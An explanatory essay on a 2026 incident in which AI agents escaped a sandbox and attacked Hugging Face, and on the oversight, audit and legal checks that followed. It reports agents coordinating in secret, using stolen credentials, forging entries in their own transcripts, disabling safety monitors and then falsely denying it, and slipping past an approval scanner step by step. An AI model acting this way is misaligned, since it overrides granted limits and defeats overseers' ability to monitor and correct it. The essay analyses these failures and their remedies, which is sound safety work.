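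Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's research systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator rights over a group of its machines. That day, eight days after agents first broke into Hugging Face, a security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory's access rights. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service.

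When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's own security was therefore the check that ended the attack. A smaller organisation with weaker defences might not have noticed the break-in, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

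### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning between June 26 and July 13, dates that OpenAI chose. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The sighting in late May and the discovery on July 19 were also outside those dates. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but still depends largely on OpenAI to explain why its checks failed.

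The investigators also depended on OpenAI for evidence. They could not search its systems or question the research model, which the company had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report before publication, though METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI did cooperate in some ways. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, and after the investigators described the gaps, it invited them back and increased the total to about 1,300.

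That was far more than three people could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A token is a chunk of text that a model processes, about three quarters of a word. Even if the average transcript was only one million tokens, or 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read all 1,300.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol's safeguards against hacking interfered with the work until OpenAI lifted them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could fully check, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. For instance, one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

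Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent, running the same model, review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The second review was further from the truth than the first, much as one would expect when reviewers' errors are correlated.

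METR found no specific instance of Sol lying in its analysis. But it states that it cannot rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled, because the model had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted. People had only six days and no practical alternative to relying on a monitor that itself needed monitoring. A model from another company would have been a better choice to read the confidential transcripts, if OpenAI had been willing to let it see them. It would have had no part in the attack, though it might still have shared some of Sol's blind spots.

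Some of the findings depend less on Sol's judgement. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. The result suggested that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This kind of sampling can show whether a collection of records is nearly complete, but not whether an AI has correctly described an agent's motives.

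The records were not fully reliable either. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained forged entries, in which an agent had tampered with the recorded commands or results. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. All the forgeries it found were small, obvious tests, and it found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of its record. But it acknowledges that it could have missed subtler forgeries.

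OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the forged entries in METR's transcripts, unless OpenAI's monitors read a different set of records. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy. Either way, a monitor that relies on an agent's transcript needs a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as a log kept by the network.

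### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In July the monitors were missing. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened monitoring that was in place.

In the first incident, on October 3, an agent switched off security alerts because it had been told not to send Slack messages. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the instruction came from an earlier search through old conversations, and that the agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had since moved on to a repair.

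In the second case, from October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent was assigned to move a program so that it matched a reference version. To do this, it removed the program's connection to the monitoring system. When the user asked about this, the agent replied that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI says the denial was false.

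One reading is that the agents were too persistent, as in the case of the old branches. Both were trying to finish a routine job, and both had instructions they could interpret broadly enough to cover the monitor. OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence of this kind.

The other reading is that the models tend to avoid being watched and look for reasons to justify it. OpenAI says that in both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, then decided that its instructions allowed weakening it. The false denial also fits this reading better, though an agent can misreport its own work by mistake. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

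Two cases are too few to settle whether agents tend to avoid oversight, but an experiment could help. Researchers could give agents instructions that seem to cover either a monitor or an unrelated part of a program, such as a usage counter. If agents removed the monitor more often than the unrelated part, that would be evidence of such a tendency. OpenAI is testing for one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, and says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

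OpenAI did not rate either case among its most severe. That seems reasonable if the agents did nothing else wrong, but the danger of disabling a monitor depends on what happens while it is off. Even without knowing the agents' motives, developers can keep agents from weakening their own monitors, by mistake or on purpose, by denying them the ability to change those monitors. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable.

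### The case for ordinary security measures

Withholding a permission is an ordinary security measure that requires no AI. Several security specialists attribute the attack on Hugging Face to neglect of such measures. If they are right, companies should fix permissions and network boundaries before they spend heavily on AI monitors.

Srinivas Mukkamala, chief executive of the security company Securin, told SecurityBrief UK that OpenAI had trusted its sandbox without testing it against an autonomous attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends strict limits on outgoing connections, credentials that expire quickly, and giving each program only the access it needs (least privilege). It points out that the whole attack grew out of one shared service with broader access than it needed. Mowshowitz also argues that the agents should never have been able to write to that service.

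Much of the evidence from the incident supports them. The first message board depended only on a shared login with too much access, not on any software flaw. The alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from conventional monitoring of networks, systems and credentials. Hugging Face cut off the last agents' access, which didn't require anyone to understand their reasoning.

Ordinary security measures also have limits. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. In its technical report, the company calls basic security measures "as vital as ever" but warns against relying on any single one. Agents also need some access to do useful work, and they can misuse whatever access they have.

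Harm may appear only in the sequence of actions, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of installing a package, looking up a credential and contacting an outside server. OpenAI describes another case, in which a model learned the blind spots of an approval system and got around a scanner through a series of acceptable-looking steps, though the purpose was explicit in its reasoning. A rule that checks one permission at a time would miss such a sequence, but a monitor that reads the whole session could catch it.

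The strongest argument for using AI is the volume of records. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Hugging Face also used AI during the attack, switching to an open-weight model on its own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance advises other organisations to vet such a model in advance.

However, volume matters more for understanding an attack than for stopping one. A program with a simple rule can detect when a sandbox meant to have no internet access contacts an outside server. OpenAI has since made changes of this kind, such as removing Artifactory from the agents' environment and adding a second layer of network controls around the riskiest work.

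The attack is stronger evidence for ordinary security than for AI monitors. Tighter permissions would have removed the channel the agents used to organise. An AI monitor would have given people another warning, and they had not acted decisively on the earlier ones. AI monitors are more useful when an agent must have broad access and the harm comes from how it uses that access.

### What published incidents can show

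A well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and shows how it happened. The July incident showed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents could organise an attack together, which a company might previously have doubted. Companies can now check their own systems for the same weaknesses, such as shared logins and evaluations without monitors.

An incident report cannot show how often such failures happen. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week, but it withheld the exact number. The 1,200 that used the message board were 6% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, and a smaller share if there were more. Even an exact share would apply only to an unusual test, in which some tasks were probably impossible, there were fewer safeguards than usual, and some agents had enough computing power to run for days.

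Companies also influence which incidents the public hears about. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They could reconstruct the episode because the wiki kept a public edit history. Outsiders have no such record when an agent misbehaves only inside a company's systems.

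A company that publishes a report on an incident decides what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account. Outside investigators face subtle pressure because they depend on companies for access. METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but other investigators who need a company's permission to return will feel the same pressure.

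Counting published incidents can therefore make a careful company look worse than a careless one. The number that a company publishes is the number that happen, multiplied by the share it detects and the share of those it discloses. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be:

| | Incidents | Share detected | Share of detected incidents disclosed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
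| Company A | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| Company B | 40 | 20% | 50% | 4 |

Suppose Company B has four times as many incidents as Company A but publishes half as many. Punishing companies for the incidents they publish would give Company A a reason to look less carefully or publish less. It would help to require companies to report every incident above a set severity, how much of their agents' activity they monitor, and how many incidents their monitors miss in tests. OpenAI said in September that it would publish its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

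## Laws, auditors and company governance as checks on those in charge

A check on the people who run an AI company has to come from someone they do not control. OpenAI, for example, can rewrite a reporting framework that it writes for itself. How strong a check an institution can be depends on what it may see, what it may stop, who pays it, and who can remove it. An auditor who may read every file is of little use if the company can cancel the contract after a bad report. A court with the power to halt a model also needs someone to tell it what the model has done.

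### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
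- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police.

An inspector can check whether a stop button works much more easily than whether reviewers resist automation bias. Green found that laws often give people oversight duties they cannot perform. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could still ask for evidence from a test like the one Anthropic ran on its 1,053 testers.

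Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then it will not cover most coding agents at AI companies, because the act classifies systems by use and software development is not on its high-risk list.

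Under separate rules in the act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU's guidelines count breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as serious cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test these models and restrict their sale in the EU.

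California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with what happens inside AI companies. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, normally every three months.

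State officials therefore see what a company chooses to write about itself. SB 53 gives them no power to inspect the company's systems or block a model, though the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can also write one plan for the law and follow another. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance plan contains nothing binding on internal use. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz describes this plan as a submission for the law, separate from the plan Anthropic treats as real.

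Illinois's SB 315 follows the Californian model but adds an outside audit, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*. An auditor could at least check whether a company follows the plan it has published.

### Who can stop a company in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

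California's two claims against OpenAI rest on broad state laws that long predate AI agents. One is that OpenAI engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, including making misleading statements about safety. The other is that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or many people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as ‘Public Nuisance’ Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

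Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, but the other remedies Bonta seeks matter more. He asks a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from unlawful conduct.

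OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The attorney general is a relatively independent check. Taxpayers fund the office, voters can remove its head, and it can subpoena records that a company would not volunteer. Its weakness is timing, since the suit came four months after the attack. Other states want courts to act before another attack happens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* says that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

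Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December. In June two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, released a draft that would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply much of California's approach nationwide and add an emergency power to shut down models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes, so the bills may change considerably.

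The federal government has already cut off access to AI models without a dedicated AI law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models on June 12. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Export controls work quickly, but Congress did not design them for AI safety, and companies have to guess what would trigger them.

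### Evaluators on the inside

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. Altman soon endorsed the idea for OpenAI. On September 29 the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord that encourages them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw without breaking any law.

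An evaluator who sees only the finished model is too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. At OpenAI, for example, staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the attack.

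Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's staff will observe training, speak with employees and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they formed a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

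Accenture could lose more than an evaluation contract if it published something Anthropic disliked. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove this pressure. But an evaluator the company doesn't pay still depends on it for access. According to Mowshowitz, companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

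Funding is a wider problem for the evaluators, which are mostly small nonprofits. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay them and what business model could sustain them.

Financial auditing is a useful comparison because listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by limiting companies' influence over their auditors, though companies still pay them. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee, the auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects auditors' work. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would break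 the rule limiting an auditor's other business with its client.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also suggests that payment affects what auditors report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger from an AI system. Still, AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing their own evaluators.

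A fund would not address the other common complaint, that evaluators and companies belong to the same circle. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but tied to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) also reports attacks on evaluators over such ties.

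Hot Air goes too far in treating these ties as control. METR has publicly reported serious weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which an auditor controlled by the company would have had reason to hide. But people with similar training and friends may overlook the same problems, just as similar AI monitors do. A company would learn more from several evaluators with different backgrounds than from a second group in the same circle.

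### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator's access also depends on employees willing to talk. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

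OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the investigation also found a serious breach beyond what the researchers had described. It has not said publicly what that breach was. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it is still committed to embedding outside assessors.

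Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. Companies do need to stop staff from leaking secrets, and evaluators with access to confidential material have to respect that. But OpenAI itself decides what its staff may tell the people examining it. Wang warned that remaining employees would now expect to lose their jobs if they worked closely with outside safety groups. They could have that fear even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because they do not know what they are allowed to share.

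A written agreement between a company and its evaluator could set out what employees may share. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not clearly protect them when they talk to a private evaluator. Legislators could extend the protections to cover those conversations.

### The Trust and the Foundation

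Anthropic and OpenAI each have an internal body that is supposed to put the public's interests ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

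Anthropic's stock market listing in November left this power in place. The Trust chose only one of five directors in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, so its formal power has grown since then. But the listing changed the balance of power around the Trust. The seven co-founders now have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including elections for directors the Trust does not choose. Public investors share the other 49.9% and cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy.

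This protects Anthropic from investors who might want to weaken its safety work for profit, but it also protects the founders from investors who think they are running the company badly. Because the Trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but they still have a large personal interest in how the company does.

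It is less clear who checks the trustees. The public cannot vote them out. Under the original terms Anthropic described in 2023, trustees choose their successors, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without its consent.

OpenAI's equivalent body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the business that builds the models. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop a model's release, a more direct power than the Trust has. However, the Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and at the restructuring most of its directors also sat on the company's board, which meant they were partly supervising themselves. California's suit names both the Foundation and the company as defendants.

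OpenAI's history also shows that a legal power can fail in practice. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they used their power against a popular chief executive.

| Institution | May see | May stop | Who pays | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Records obtained by subpoena or in court | Unlawful conduct, if a judge agrees | Taxpayers | Voters |
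| European Commission | Documents, and models it tests | Sale of a model in the EU | EU budget | European Parliament |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training, staff and deployment | Nothing that Anthropic has announced | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | What the company and its directors provide | Company decisions, by replacing directors | Trustees have no financial stake | No outside body |
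| OpenAI Foundation | What its directors and safety committee receive | A model's release | Largely its stake in OpenAI | Its own board; state officials supervise charities |

The institutions that see most of a company's daily work depend on the company, while the independent ones with the power to stop it usually learn of problems late. It would be better if inside evaluators reported their findings to someone outside the company who can act on them.

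### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such a connection. His outline for a federal law, published on November 30, has five parts:

1. Companies assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models and audit companies. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
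3. Evaluators from the government or licensed organisations work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build later ones.
5. A qualified agency sets safety requirements for each level of capability and blocks models that do not meet them, even if they pose no immediate danger.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. It limits how many generations of AI can be built in a year. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. That would allow 26 generations a year, so it gives people time to look at a new model but hardly limits the pace.

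The limit would be difficult to enforce from outside the company. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's proposal with Cold War arms treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. The fourth part of the plan therefore depends on the third, because only someone inside the company could see which model is doing the research.

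Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Regulatory capture

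Other critics see the plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The New Indian Express traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this well before the November essay. In August he predicted that testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", with developers waiting for approval of their models as drivers wait at a licensing office. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his prediction that China would win as a result.

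The cost of complying is a real concern, because a company with many lawyers can absorb it more easily than a start-up. The burden on start-ups depends largely on which companies the law covers. Amodei says his proposals fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air says draft legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, while today's strongest models use about 10²⁷. Under that definition, the law could cover a company whose model took 1% of the computing power used at the frontier. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Congress could address this part of the objection by raising the threshold and updating it regularly.

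According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. A hostile official with the power to block training could use it against a company that had offended the government. Separate courts and published reasons would reduce this danger, but each also makes it slower to stop a model.

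### How hard it should be to stop a developer

Anthropic's own draft bill, which became public in October, focused much more on preventing abuse by officials. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would have to be imminent and exceed the thresholds in SB 53. Companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

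Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that this power to halt a model would be almost impossible to use. The commerce secretary would have to personally approve the case and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the department's expertise, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. One clause seemed intended to take away states' power to halt dangerous models too, but it had no legal effect as written.

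Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a reluctant or hostile commerce secretary could not block every case. The judge would still protect against abuse.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. He also pointed to improvements, such as letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model and requiring reports when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

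A court should require less proof to halt a model when the possible harm is larger. If halting the model costs *C* and the disaster would cost *L*, a halt is worthwhile when the probability of disaster exceeds *C* / *L*. If a halt costs $1 billion, that threshold is 10% for a $10 billion disaster and 0.1% for a $1 trillion disaster. A rule that always requires proof of imminent danger does not adjust for this, and it would be most harmful where the possible loss is greatest.

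The cost *C* should also include the harm from wrongful or politically motivated halts, which is a reason to keep halts short. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. If a court had to review the order within days, a mistaken halt would do less harm, and officials could justify acting on weaker evidence.

| Federal proposal | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
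|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency shutdown by the government | Permanently overrides state rules it covers |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the commerce secretary's request | Overrides some rules on disclosure, audits and incidents |
| Amodei's November outline | A qualified agency, under a set procedure | States may go further in most areas |

The November outline is stronger than the draft Anthropic circulated weeks earlier. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to capture its regulator would have little reason to ask for either. But an essay does not bind Anthropic, and the next text it offers Congress will be better evidence of what it supports.

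### Designs that divide power

These proposals all divide power between companies, governments and evaluators. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count certain advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems already shape decisions and information on a scale that the law associates with institutions, so rules for products or online platforms don't cover part of what the systems do. They do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal personhood.

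Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They ask who gains each kind when an institution adopts an AI system. A bank that lets AI decide on loans, for example, may gain economic power over applicants while its staff lose track of how loan decisions are made. They propose spreading authority across several centres and levels of government, as in a federal system, so that each can limit the others.

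Asking who gains power is useful because a system can pass every safety test and still concentrate control. Treating AI as a separate power in a constitution is riskier. A company chooses how its AI system is trained and can change or withdraw it, so the system may not be an independent check on the company.

Governments that use AI face a related loss of checks. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have values and interests of their own. AI systems that replaced them might simply obey. LawAI suggests that Congress should approve major government deployments of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials. Elected representatives could then refuse a system before the executive branch came to depend on it.

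In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes building a limit, or "leash", into the AI itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or dismissing an employee, the AI would ask a person for approval. The person must understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach them the necessary background and quiz them to confirm they have understood it.

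The quiz addresses the main failure in the experiments on approval prompts, where people agreed to commands without reading them, but it would be slow. Someone who needed half an hour per decision could approve only 16 in an eight-hour day, so the rule could cover only a small share of what agents do. Schulman expects strong pressure to abandon the leash for this reason. He considers it a more serious problem that people whose jobs are at risk could lobby regulators to define ever more actions as consequential, which would remove many of AI's benefits.

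Another weakness is that the AI seeking approval also teaches the person who grants it. An agent with a bad plan could leave the main objection out of its lesson, and the person could then pass the quiz and approve the plan. A second AI, or preferably a person with no stake in the decision, should present the case against the plan. This check also works only if the AI keeps enforcing it on itself, so it cannot replace permissions that the AI cannot change.

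On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. So far the Compact is a plan for negotiations, with no inspectors and no power to stop anyone. Its value will depend largely on whether governments agree to have their own compliance checked as well as that of companies.

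### Regulators' expertise, and whether AI could supply it

Any agency with the power to block a model would need people who can tell dangerous models from safe ones, and most of those people work for AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal body for testing models. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts its resources at $10 million. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year.

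The House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would be a large increase, though money alone cannot quickly produce experienced staff. The FRONTIER Act would give enforcement to a new under secretary and leave CAISI out, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, so the officials with legal power might lack technical knowledge. California has tried to combine legal power with technical knowledge. In 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

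Even well-funded experts would struggle to predict a model's behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. An agency should therefore keep the power to act on new evidence after approving a model.

Regulators could use AI to make up for some of the shortage. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws will not be enough to control an executive branch with superintelligent AI unless the people who oversee that branch and enforce the laws also use AI. The same reasoning applies to companies. A regulator that received a million transcripts could have AI sort them and send the most worrying to its staff, as METR did on a smaller scale at OpenAI.

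Regulators that used AI would have the same problems that companies have with AI monitors. If a regulator rented its AI from a company it supervised, that company could also change the model, withdraw it or learn what the investigators were looking for. An open-weight model on the regulator's own machines would avoid that risk, but might be weaker than the systems under review.

The regulator could find out how much its AI misses by adding altered records of past incidents to the files and having staff check a sample of what the AI dismisses. Legal decisions, such as whether to halt a model, should stay with officials who must give reasons that a court can examine.

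## Whether people who understand the risk may govern it for everyone else

Because AI companies employ most of the people with the relevant expertise, it is tempting to let those experts decide what to do about the dangers of AI. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An advanced AI system that escaped control could harm everyone, including people who never use AI.
2. Only a few people understand the danger well enough to prevent it.
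3. Some mistakes would be irreversible, so society could not learn by trial and error.
4. Those few people should therefore decide on everyone's behalf.

The conclusion is a form of *guardianship*, or rule by people thought to know best, on behalf of others who did not choose them and cannot remove them. The fourth step could be false even if the first three are true, because knowing the most about a danger does not by itself give someone the right to decide what others must accept. The argument also requires that knowledgeable people broadly agree with one another and put the public's interests ahead of their own.

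### From Plato to nuclear weapons

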